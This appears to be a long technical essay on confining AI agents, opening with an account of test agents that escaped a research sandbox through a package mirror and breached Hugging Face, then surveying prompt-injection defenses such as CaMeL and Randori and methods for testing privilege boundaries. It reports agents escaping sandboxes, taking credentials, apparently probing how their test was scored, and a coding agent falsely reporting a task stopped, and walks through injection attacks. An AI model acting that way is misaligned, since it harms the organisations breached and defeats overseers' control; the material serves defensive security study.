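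IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the two flaws Hugging Face identified. One exposed a worker's local files, and the other let a dataset run code on the worker. The agents used the first to obtain production credentials before they had run any code at Hugging Face. Read access alone was enough, as it was with the Linux capability that lets a program read any file.

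The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. How much they could reach with each credential depended on the permissions its owner had attached to it. One agent got a temporary credential for a single machine, which let it read information about that machine but not the cluster's stored secrets. Another agent, which had captured the same kind of worker, used the worker's account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. That secret revealed about 54 destinations and allowed broad inspection of one cluster.

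Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests. The company's own losses were larger and, according to OpenAI's report, included four private code repositories and credentials for cloud services, the internal network and the staff messaging system.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI blocked the test and required every workload in that research environment to run in a micro virtual machine, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It initially denied these workloads all outbound network access. It also cut them off from the mirror, which it later removed from the environment.

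Removing the mirror was the most important of these changes because it removed the service that could act on the agents' behalf. The micro virtual machines strengthen the isolation that agents broke on July 9, but they would not have prevented the breach if agents inside them could still have used the mirror. Denying outbound access has the same limitation, since a workload doesn't need its own connection if a service it is allowed to contact will make one for it.

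OpenAI's longer-term plan prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access, so a reviewer must take into account the connections of every service those workloads can use. The plan also adds two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster, and aims to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network rules.

The plan keeps one helper, a service that supplies cached web content. High-risk workloads may still use this service where needed, and other workloads may sometimes have it fetch live pages. A cache filled in advance needs no internet access when an agent makes a request, but one that fetches pages on demand is much like the old mirror. The protection for high-risk workloads therefore depends on whether they can trigger a live fetch, directly or through a workload that is allowed to. This is a practical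 concern because some agents had already used WebCache for unapproved access on May 26, in unrelated work.

### An ordinary error or a new kind of attacker?

Much of the breach looks like the result of ordinary infrastructure errors. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, connected them to a service that could contact the internet, left a machine exposed to a published kernel flaw, and let the test continue after the June 27 alert. Hugging Face put production credentials in a process that opened strangers' files. Security engineers have warned against such arrangements for decades, and OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

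Other test incidents in 2026 fit this reading even better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that models under test had hacked real systems. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, leaving no barrier between the models and real systems. One model could therefore publish a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

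OpenAI and JFrog emphasize the agents' capabilities more. The agents found several unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product and combined them with leaked credentials and small misconfigurations. Hundreds of agents worked on the attack at once, and Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions from July 9 to 13. OpenAI concludes that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. JFrog puts the computing time for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours. Few attackers could afford that, although a flaw takes little computing time to exploit once someone has found it.

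Both companies have an interest in this interpretation because an unprecedented attacker makes their mistakes look harder to avoid. California's attorney general, who has the opposite interest, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleged that inadequate testing and safeguards had allowed the breach and that OpenAI had told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. No court has tested these claims.

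The agents' ability explains how quickly they found the flaws, but a flaw in the mirror was enough to let them out because the design allowed the mirror to contact the internet. Without that access, the same agents could have found the same flaws and still had no route through the mirror to Hugging Face. A skilled person in one of those containers could also have used the mirror to get out, though probably not as fast. The infrastructure errors are therefore the more useful explanation for someone judging a design. The agents' ability mainly affects how soon a weak design is exploited, and the next escape came two days after the repair, which suggests that the time may be very short.

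Most of what outsiders know about the isolation measures and their repairs comes from OpenAI. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident, concentrating on the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. They didn't examine OpenAI's repairs or check the claims in its report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

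It is also unclear how well the repairs have worked. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring had improved since June, but an agent could still escape from at least one of its sandboxes.

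## Splitting the model: privileged and quarantined models

Sandboxes, brokers and network rules confine an agent from the outside, but a prompt injection can still make the agent do anything those limits allow. Another design puts a boundary inside the agent. One language model plans the work and may call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text and has no tools. OpenSSH similarly uses one process to parse what strangers send and another to hold the privileges.

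### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split for assistants that handle a user's email and other private data. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model processes anything an attacker might have written, and Willison expects it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller, an ordinary program, calls both models, runs the tools and stores the results.

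The privileged model receives variable names from the controller instead of the content they refer to. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2, and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model issues a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user without passing its text to the privileged model.

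Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort a message into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category but can't hide an instruction in the answer. With *n* categories, each answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a compromised model choosing from four categories can pass on at most two bits per answer.

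Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and he warned that one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats whatever the user enters as trusted, so it would not have stopped the prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code in February 2026.

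### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

The 2023 design also lets an attacker change the data that the quarantined model returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there, even though the privileged model never saw the hostile text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to deal with it.

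Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL works. The privileged model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might allow the agent to send email only to trusted recipients.

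CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data and don't grant access as Hardy's capabilities do. They are closer to RLBox's marks on untrusted values, except that CaMeL's labels also apply to anything the program computes from a labeled value.

The quarantined model can be small, because extracting an address is easier than planning. It could run on the user's computer, so the company providing the privileged model never receives the user's messages.

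### One request, step by step

Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send the sales report to the address in the latest message. The message contains a customer's address, but an attacker has hidden two instructions in it, to give Eve's address instead and to forward Alice's password-reset emails to Eve. The privileged model sees only Alice's request and writes a program with four steps.

| Step in the program | What happens | Labels on the result |
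|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest message | The interpreter retrieves the message, including the hostile text | From an outside sender |
| Ask the quarantined model for the address in the message | The model obeys the hostile text and returns Eve's address | From an outside sender |
| Fetch the sales report | The interpreter retrieves the file that Alice named | From Alice's files, for her company to read |
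| Send the report to the address | The policy doesn't list Eve as a trusted recipient, so the interpreter stops and asks Alice | None, because nothing has gone out |

The instruction to forward the password-reset emails fails because no step in the program forwards them and the quarantined model has no tools. The false address reaches the last step, where the interpreter stops because the address came from the message and isn't on the list. The interpreter can't check whether an address is correct, so it would also stop at a new customer's real address.

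Alice then has to notice that the address is wrong. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users tire of such requests, as Anthropic's users did, and also lists the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself.

### What a captured quarantined model can do

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, expresses the two-model design mathematically and checks the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step. In this account, the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each query gives the quarantined model some values *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and stores its answer. An honest model returns *q*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). A captured model returns *q*′(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where the attacker chooses the function *q*′. Everything else about the agent stays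 the same, which has the following consequences:

- The agent can make only the tool calls that the plan contains.
- The attacker controls each answer, and through it any value that the plan computes from it, such as the recipient of an email.
- If the plan branches on an answer, the attacker chooses the branch.
- The false answer can depend on everything in the query, including secrets, but the model can't look up anything else.

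A broad plan weakens the protection against attackers adding steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an example from a test of CaMeL with its policies switched off. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that included every tool and used the file's contents to select which one to call, so an attacker who controlled the file could call any tool without adding a step to the plan.

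The inputs to a query also need care. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan gives the quarantined model Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has it draft a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. A model working as intended would use only the email, but a compromised one can copy the notes into its reply.

Dongol decides whether this is a leak by comparing the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if, whenever the attacker can tell two versions of the user's secrets apart, they could also do so by sending some message to the reference agent. This test allows disclosures that the user intended, such as telling anyone who requests a meeting when Alice is free. Copying the notes fails the test because the reference agent never reveals them.

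Labels prevent this leak if the interpreter marks any answer based on the notes as private and blocks private values from being sent, but this also blocks the honest reply. A better plan would give the quarantined model only the email, since a model can't copy notes it never received. Least privilege therefore applies to the data in a query as well as to the tools a model has.

### What the labels leave open

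| What the attacker does with a false answer | Do the labels prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Redirects a private file to an unknown address | Yes, unless the user approves it |
| Copies private data into a message to an outsider | Yes, but they may also block an honest message |
| Redirects a file from one trusted recipient to another | No, if the policy treats both alike |
| Tells the user that a forged invoice is genuine | No |
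| Reveals private data through the branch that the plan takes | Only if the labels also cover branches |

If Alice's policy trusts both Bob and Carol, a compromised model can return Carol's address when Alice meant Bob's. A narrower policy for each file would help, but someone would have to write each one. The false statement about the invoice involves no forbidden call, but Alice may pay the invoice herself after reading it.

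Leaks through branches are less obvious. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer from the quarantined model. Neither number is secret, so the message passes a check on its labels. But a captured model that has seen the private notes can base its answer on their contents, and the attacker learns one bit. CaMeL's designers intended to close this channel with a strict mode that also labels values according to the branches that led to them. Dongol did not model that mode.

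Garby and colleagues describe how information can leak from CaMeL through a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, both set to true. If the user's bank balance is above some threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. When the balance is high, the program skips that last change. CaMeL labels variables only on branches that run, so *rich* keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A captured quarantined model couldn't write this code, so the plan would already have to contain the pattern.

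The repair loop is a more general weakness. If a program fails, CaMeL tries again, and the loop managing these attempts is ordinary Python that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, which reduces the leak but isn't guaranteed to stop it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made CaMeL treat the value as trusted. The interpreter is part of the trusted computing base, so it needs the same scrutiny as OpenSSH's monitor.

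### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. CaMeL's paper claims the system "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in the paper's own tests. One replaced payment instructions in a file the user had told the agent to follow. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the text that the benchmark checks for.

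Later tests by other researchers found a large loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They also tested their own system, Randori, whose plan can "endorse" an untrusted value by declaring it acceptable for a sensitive use.

| System | Language model | Ordinary tasks completed, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
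| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL still separates the two models when its policies are off, and that separation alone stopped nearly every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task gave no reason to include in the plan. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also kept the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

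The policies still seem worth having. The test used only nine attack goals, and in the other 47 combinations a plan written for the user's task could be enough to carry out the attack. An attacker who knew that nobody was checking values would concentrate on those cases.

Tests on other parts of AgentDojo also found a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The run may understate CaMeL's performance because a rival adapted it. Still, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial loss of usefulness when it applied CaMeL to individual agents.

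### Randori: practice first, then act

Randori tries to recover the lost tasks without giving up the labels. Its privileged model writes a program and tests it in an artificial environment whose tools return harmless data. The model can revise the program as often as necessary because nothing in that environment is secret or hostile. Randori runs the program on the real data only once it works, and doesn't retry there, which removes the leak through repeated attempts.

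Endorsement is for tasks such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Labels alone would block the payment because the account number comes from an untrusted source. Randori lets the privileged model write an endorsement of the number into the program before the agent reads the file. An attacker therefore can't get the model to add an endorsement, but can exploit one that is already there.

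Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way. The user told the agent to read a file and pay as instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues say forbidding endorsement blocks this attack. In the table, the agent also completes five or six fewer of the 48 tasks when endorsement is forbidden, depending on the model.

Randori has stronger theoretical support than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues proved that in a program without endorsements, secret or untrusted inputs can't influence results labeled public or trusted, apart from what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. They checked the proof by computer, and it applies to the interpreter they actually run. But someone still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks in the sensitive tools, and nothing stops the privileged model from endorsing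 too much. The measurements cover only banking tasks, and the margins of error for task completion rates are around 20 percentage points, so the results support the claim that Randori is about as useful as CaMeL without policies, but not that it is more useful.

Both systems rely on the privileged model to write a plan that serves the user. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) instead treats the agent itself as the attacker and checks its actions. One component drafts an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out, and a fourth reviews the records. In 313 test cases, this design reduced the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 percent and wrongly denied 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. Without the operating system's sandbox, the attack success rate was 30.8 percent. These checks could complement a two-model design, because they still apply if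 the privileged model makes a bad plan.

### Withdrawing tools instead of adding a model

A designer can also separate planning from reading in time. The agent starts with all its tools and loses the dangerous ones when it first reads untrusted text, just as OpenSSH's child process gives up its privileges before it handles network traffic. Dongol proves that this prevents additional leaks under any fixed plan if the agent never gets the tools back. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call and that the attacker sees only the calls that reach them, not when those calls occur.

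Withdrawing an agent's email tool is safe only if it happens before the agent reads a hostile email. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, an injected instruction can make it send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If it loses the tool between the two reads, it can still leak anything private that was already in its memory. However, withdrawing the tool before the email means the agent can't reply after reading it, which many users would want it to do.

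### IsolateGPT separates applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) places the boundary between applications. An assistant may use applications from several companies, and their descriptions and data usually share one model's context. A dishonest ride-booking application could therefore tell the model to inflate a competitor's fares. IsolateGPT gives each application its own instance of the model in a separate environment. A central hub sends the user's requests to the right application and, with the user's permission, carries messages between applications in a defined format.

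Suppose a hostile email contains instructions for the assistant to send out documents from the user's cloud drive. In IsolateGPT, the model that handles email can't open the drive and must send a request through the hub, where the user can refuse it. But the same model reads the email and uses the email application's functions, so a compromised model could presumably misuse those functions without involving another application. CaMeL guards against this by giving the model that reads the email no functions to call.

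IsolateGPT has smaller drawbacks. Wu and colleagues report that it completed the same benchmark requests as a version without isolation, and that isolation added less than 30 percent to the running time for about three quarters of them. One likely reason is that the model inside each application can still decide what to do next based on what it reads. The two boundaries protect against different attackers, and a system could use both.

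### When the plan has to change

The main objection to CaMeL is that many plans depend on what the agent reads. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that agents revise their plans as they learn new facts or receive clarifications, and that fixed access policies soon become inadequate. An agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface is an extreme case, because it normally looks at the screen before every action.

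*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), which shares authors with the CaMeL paper, responds to this objection. It argues that the situations an agent meets on a screen are varied but mostly predictable, so the privileged model can write a plan in advance with a branch for each. A quarantined model describes the screen, another query checks the description against a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the interpreter chooses the branch. Roughly half of each plan never runs, and the plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

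On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, though some smaller models improved by up to 19 percent. These results show that advance planning can work even where it seems least suitable, but many users would not accept losing at least 43 percent of the strongest models' performance.

An attacker can also exploit branches in the plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website without leaving its plan. Labels help little here because the same click can close a notice or delete a file. Comparing the screen with the web page's code, or asking a second model, makes such attacks harder, but the researchers designed attacks to get around each check.

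FIDES, another two-model system, requests one action at a time and hides the results of earlier tool calls from the privileged model. The plan can then develop during the task, but still not in response to the hidden text. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that neither approach suits a task whose steps are written in untrusted data.

A user who tells a model to make whatever payment a file specifies has let the file's author decide what happens. A label can show where the payment details came from, but not whether the user would have agreed to them. Fixed rules like ScopeGate's could still limit the loss.

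## Testing a design by assuming the helper is captured, and choosing a repair

Dongol could prove what a captured quarantined model can do because the mathematical description of the agent is small and exact. Few working systems have such a proof, so their reviewers have to find out by experiment. They replace the helper with a hostile program, give it everything the real helper has, and see what it manages to read or change.

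The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, name three things that make a boundary testable: a clear statement of what the attacker controls, a way to imitate that attacker, and ideally an automatic way to tell when the boundary has failed. They built all three for a sandbox that separates the engine's memory from the rest of the renderer process. Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox at any moment. A test build gives ordinary JavaScript the same power, so a tester can attack the boundary without first finding a bug in the engine.

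### The test procedure

1. List what a captured helper must never be able to read, change or cause.
2. Replace the helper with a stand-in, a hostile program that has the helper's account, open files, network access and credentials.
3. Run each attack with the defenses off, to confirm that it works when nothing stops it.
4. Turn the defenses on and have the stand-in send malformed, reordered and repeated requests, as well as well-formed requests for things it shouldn't get.
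5. Inspect the protected data and state directly, without relying on the replies.
6. Remove one defense at a time, then pairs that overlap.
7. Run the system's ordinary work in the same configuration.
8. Repeat the test after any change to the helper's rights or to the interface.

The test should run on a copy of the system that has fake secrets and no route to anyone else's machines, because several of the 2026 incidents began as tests.

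In the earlier example of the parser, the cache and the updater, the stand-in would run under the parser's account and write to the cache. It would leave an unsigned file, then an old release with a valid signature, then a file that changes after the updater has verified it. The reviewer would compare the core's program file with a copy made beforehand. With the signature check turned off, the updater should install the unsigned file. If it doesn't, something else is blocking the file, and the reviewer has learned nothing about the signature check.

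The list in step 1 limits what the test can find. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, for example, states that a captured renderer shouldn't be able to forge a message's source website or receive messages broadcast for another site. Each item on such a list can become a test with a clear answer. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, has separate lists for harm to the host and for data or attacks that leave over the network. A reviewer with only the first list would have missed the upload flaw in Claude Cowork, which did no harm to the host.

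### Building a stand-in with the helper's real rights

The stand-in should start through the same launcher as the real helper, so that it inherits the same open files and leftover memory. A stand-in with fewer rights than the real helper can make a weak design look sound.

For an AI agent, the stand-in is a script that issues the agent's own tool calls. Li and colleagues used scripts because a model may not try the forbidden action. In one test, all three coding agents allowed a shell command to contact an internal server. When a real model made the decisions, Claude Code's agent never attempted this in five runs. A tester who had run only the model would have wrongly concluded that Claude Code blocks the connection.

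Chromium has permanent tests of this kind for the browser process. In one, a simulated captured renderer requests a file dialog with a default file name outside the expected folder. In another, it requests a file dialog and then uses the same object to list a folder, a sequence that once caused a bug. In others, it tries to create two objects with the same identity or misreports which website a page came from.

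Testing a privileged process usually takes more tooling than testing a library. Mozilla's *Snapshots for IPC Fuzzing* (2024) explains that the interfaces of Firefox's privileged process work only inside a complete browser, and that an incorrect message can force the browser to restart. Restarting after every bad message would make a long test impractically slow. Mozilla therefore saves the state of the running browser and returns to it between tests, which also stops one test from affecting the next. It had a working prototype in 2021 and was using the method in production by 2024.

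According to Mozilla's *IPC Fuzzing with Snapshots* (2024), the simplest of these tests intercepts one message inside the privileged process and alters it just before the receiving code handles it. This test suits messages that carry a lot of data. So does ConfFuzz, which Lefeuvre and colleagues used to alter the data that libraries exchange with programs. An interface made of many small messages needs tests that also vary the sequence of messages.

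The stand-in should also crash, hang and disconnect at awkward moments, because the privileged side has to handle those events. The tester should then make the defenses themselves fail. Li and colleagues did this with the models that judge an agent's actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. They replayed five kinds of failure, including malformed answers and dropped connections. Both products blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. The same test would have shown that OpenSSH used to continue without its sandbox.

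### Judging by effects instead of replies

A component's reply may not match what happened. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. They judged their results by the files and processes in the container rather than by what Claude Code reported. In one of Chromium's tests, the renderer's script sometimes finishes before the browser has terminated the renderer, so the test deliberately ignores the script's result and waits for the termination.

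Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. The agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, while hidden text told it to include a secret. They planted a new marked secret in each run, recorded everything the receiving servers got, and compared the project's files before and after. Their two main sets of tests had 110 and 300 runs.

With a strict sandbox and no network access, no attack caused any observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in the smaller set and 12 of 24 in the larger. Adding a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent, restored the uploads. It also sent out secrets, because its rule checked the destination but not the contents. The mediator's log would have contained only approved requests to an approved address.

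In the next test, the mediator refused any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. All ordinary work succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret value without the name that preceded it on the line.

The researchers' own measurements could also mislead. In 14 ordinary runs, the files looked right but the upload had never arrived, so checking only the files would have counted those runs as successes. In a separate set of 72 runs, the detector missed three leaks that the researchers found later by decoding what the servers had received. These errors show that a reviewer should read what the receiving server got. The study can't show how often such attacks succeed, because it is small and used one model on tasks the researchers wrote.

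### When to accept a pass

A design passes a test if all of the following hold:

- The attack succeeded with the defenses off.
- The stand-in actually attempted it with the defenses on.
- No protected data left, and no protected state changed, even after other programs had acted on the files the stand-in left behind.
- The expected defense was the one that stopped it.
- Ordinary work still succeeded.

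Chromium's tests show why a test should check for a specific defense. Some pass only if the browser terminates the renderer for a particular reason, so an unrelated error doesn't count as a pass. Others, according to comments in the code, pass if nothing crashes. Checking only for crashes is reasonable when the old bug caused one, but it would not detect a harmful request that succeeds without a crash.

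A crash doesn't always mean the boundary failed. V8's test build filters out crashes that stay inside the sandbox, because an attacker who damages only the sandbox hasn't crossed the boundary. It reports reads outside the sandbox, even though V8's developers promise only to prevent writes, because a bug that permits a read sometimes permits a write too.

| Sign of a false pass | What may have happened |
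|---|---|
| The attack also fails with the defenses off | The attack doesn't work |
| No record of an attempt | The model chose not to try, or the stand-in stopped early |
| The test looks only for crashes | A harmful request succeeded without one |
| The detector looks for exact text | The secret left in an encoded form |
| Some runs ended in errors | The tester counted failed runs as blocked attacks |
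| Ordinary work fails as well | The design blocks nearly everything |

Counting runs that end in errors as blocked can make a design look safer than it is. In another experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, 12 of 80 runs produced no valid result because a model that judged requests had failed. They left those runs unscored rather than counting them as blocked.

The number of runs matters when the outcome varies. Li and colleagues repeated each real-model test five times. Even when all five runs gave the same result, the 95 percent confidence interval for that result's true rate extended down to 57 percent. By the same formula, it takes about 73 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 5 percent. Repeating a script that always behaves the same way adds no information, so the time is better spent testing a different request.

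### Finding the defenses that matter

A defense may be useful even if removing it changes nothing in a test, because another defense may cover the same attack or no attack in the test may exercise it. Commey removed each of two defenses against a swapped directory separately, and none of ten attacks succeeded in either case. When both were removed, all ten succeeded. Overlapping defenses therefore need a test that removes them together, or a reviewer might conclude that each is unnecessary and remove both.

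The results apply only to the rights and interface that the tester used. Xen's management calls became dangerous when other domains could make them, although the code hadn't changed. A list of forbidden system calls can also become incomplete when a new kernel adds a call. Running these tests automatically with every release is the most practical way to catch such changes.

### An illustrative estimate

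Simple arithmetic shows how much separation might help and where the estimate is fragile. The numbers in this example are invented. For some fixed period, such as a year, let:

- *h* be the chance that an attacker captures the helper;
- *b* be the chance that an attacker who has captured the helper crosses to the privileged side; and
- *d* be the chance that an attacker takes over the privileged side directly.

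Without separation, an attacker who captures the helper's code compromises the whole system, so the chance of compromise is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*). With separation, the attacker must also cross the boundary between the helper and the rest of the system, so the chance is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *hb*). Both formulas assume that the direct attack and the attack through the helper are independent.

| Situation | *h* | *b* | *d* | Chance of compromise |
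|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Separation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Separation, 1,200 independent attempts to cross | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Separation, one capture in three uses a flaw on both sides | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Separation cuts the risk by about five sixths if *b* is 0.10. In the third row, each attempt to cross has a 0.001 chance of success, but there are 1,200 attempts, roughly the number of OpenAI's agents that were in contact through the mirror. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.70, so most of the benefit of separation disappears. A test of 100 attempts would probably miss the problem, because all of them would fail about 90 percent of the time.

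Real attempts aren't independent, because they all face the same software. Suppose the interface has a 0.10 chance of containing a usable flaw, and each attempt has a 0.01 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A single attempt still has a 0.001 chance of success. But if there is no flaw, all 1,200 attempts fail, so *b* is only about 0.10 and the chance of compromise returns to about 0.05. The same success rate per attempt can therefore correspond to very different risks, so a reviewer can't calculate the overall risk from it without knowing why attempts fail.

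Shared discoveries have the opposite effect. If one agent tells the others what it has learned, later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones, and all the agents benefit from a single success. A discovery in one product can also reveal a flaw in another. NVD's *CVE-2025-2857* records that Firefox's developers found a similar pattern in their own code after the attack on Chrome's Windows handles. A captured child process could make Firefox's parent process return a more powerful handle than intended. In this case the defenders looked first, but attackers can read the same announcements.

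A shared flaw can also make crossing more likely once the helper is captured. If both sides parse data with the same library, an attacker may be able to use one bug to capture the helper and then cross. In the last row of the table, one capture in three involves such a flaw, and the attacker then always crosses. After the other captures, the attacker crosses with the usual chance of 0.10. This raises *b* to 0.40 and almost triples the risk. A shared kernel has a similar effect if the flaw used to capture the helper also gives the attacker control of the kernel.

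The estimate is more useful for comparing repairs than for predicting attacks. Halving either *h* or *b* in the second row reduces the risk from 0.05 to about 0.035. No improvement to the helper or its interface can reduce the risk below 0.02, because direct attacks account for that much.

### What each repair removes and costs

| Repair | What it removes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
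| Take away rights or credentials | The harm they allow | Lost functions, or new requests for the privileged side to serve |
| Remove the helper | Its rights and its interface | Its function has to go or move elsewhere |
| Give each client a disposable copy | Access to other clients' data, and leftovers from earlier tasks | Memory and startup time, and any service the copies share |
| Allow data one way only | Attacks that need data to flow back | No answers or confirmations |
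| Rewrite in a memory-safe language | Most memory errors, and so many captures | Programming work, sometimes speed, and errors of logic |
| Verify the privileged side | Errors that the specification excludes | Years of expert work, and mistakes in the specification |
| Add a second wall of a different kind | Escapes that need only one flaw | Upkeep, and any layer that both walls depend on |

One repair is to take away some of the helper's rights, because some carry far more risk than others. Google (2023) describes a program that pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, 60 percent of submissions involved io_uring, a Linux feature that lets programs queue many input and output requests at once. Google disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and blocked Android apps from using it.

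Google probably didn't prevent 60 percent of future attacks, because researchers who want a reward choose the easiest route, and some will find another when it closes. In a later program, kernelCTF, Google runs a target system with io_uring disabled. On one kernel version, it also disables nftables, which filters network traffic. Removing access to io_uring is still a very good trade for a helper that doesn't need it, because the helper loses nothing.

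Removing a credential from a helper is often easier than removing the function that uses it. Kettle's *Building a Safer FIDO2 Key with Privilege Separation and WebAssembly* describes a hardware security key that signs a user in to websites. The code that parses requests can ask for a signature but never receives the secret key, much like OpenSSH's child process. A captured parser could still request signatures for the attacker, so the trusted code also checks that the user has pressed a button for each one.

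Narrowing a right too far blocks legitimate work. When Singh and Srinivasa allowed the agent to upload only an exact approved text, the rule stopped both attack runs but also rejected the reports from both ordinary runs, which were formatted differently. A version that ignored formatting accepted the ordinary reports and still stopped the attacks, though the test included only four runs.

**Removing the helper** works if the system can do without its function or get it from something with fewer rights, such as a store of packages that administrators fill in advance. OpenAI, for example, removed the package mirror from its research environment. If developers instead move the helper's code into the privileged side, *b* becomes 1 again and the estimate returns to 0.31.

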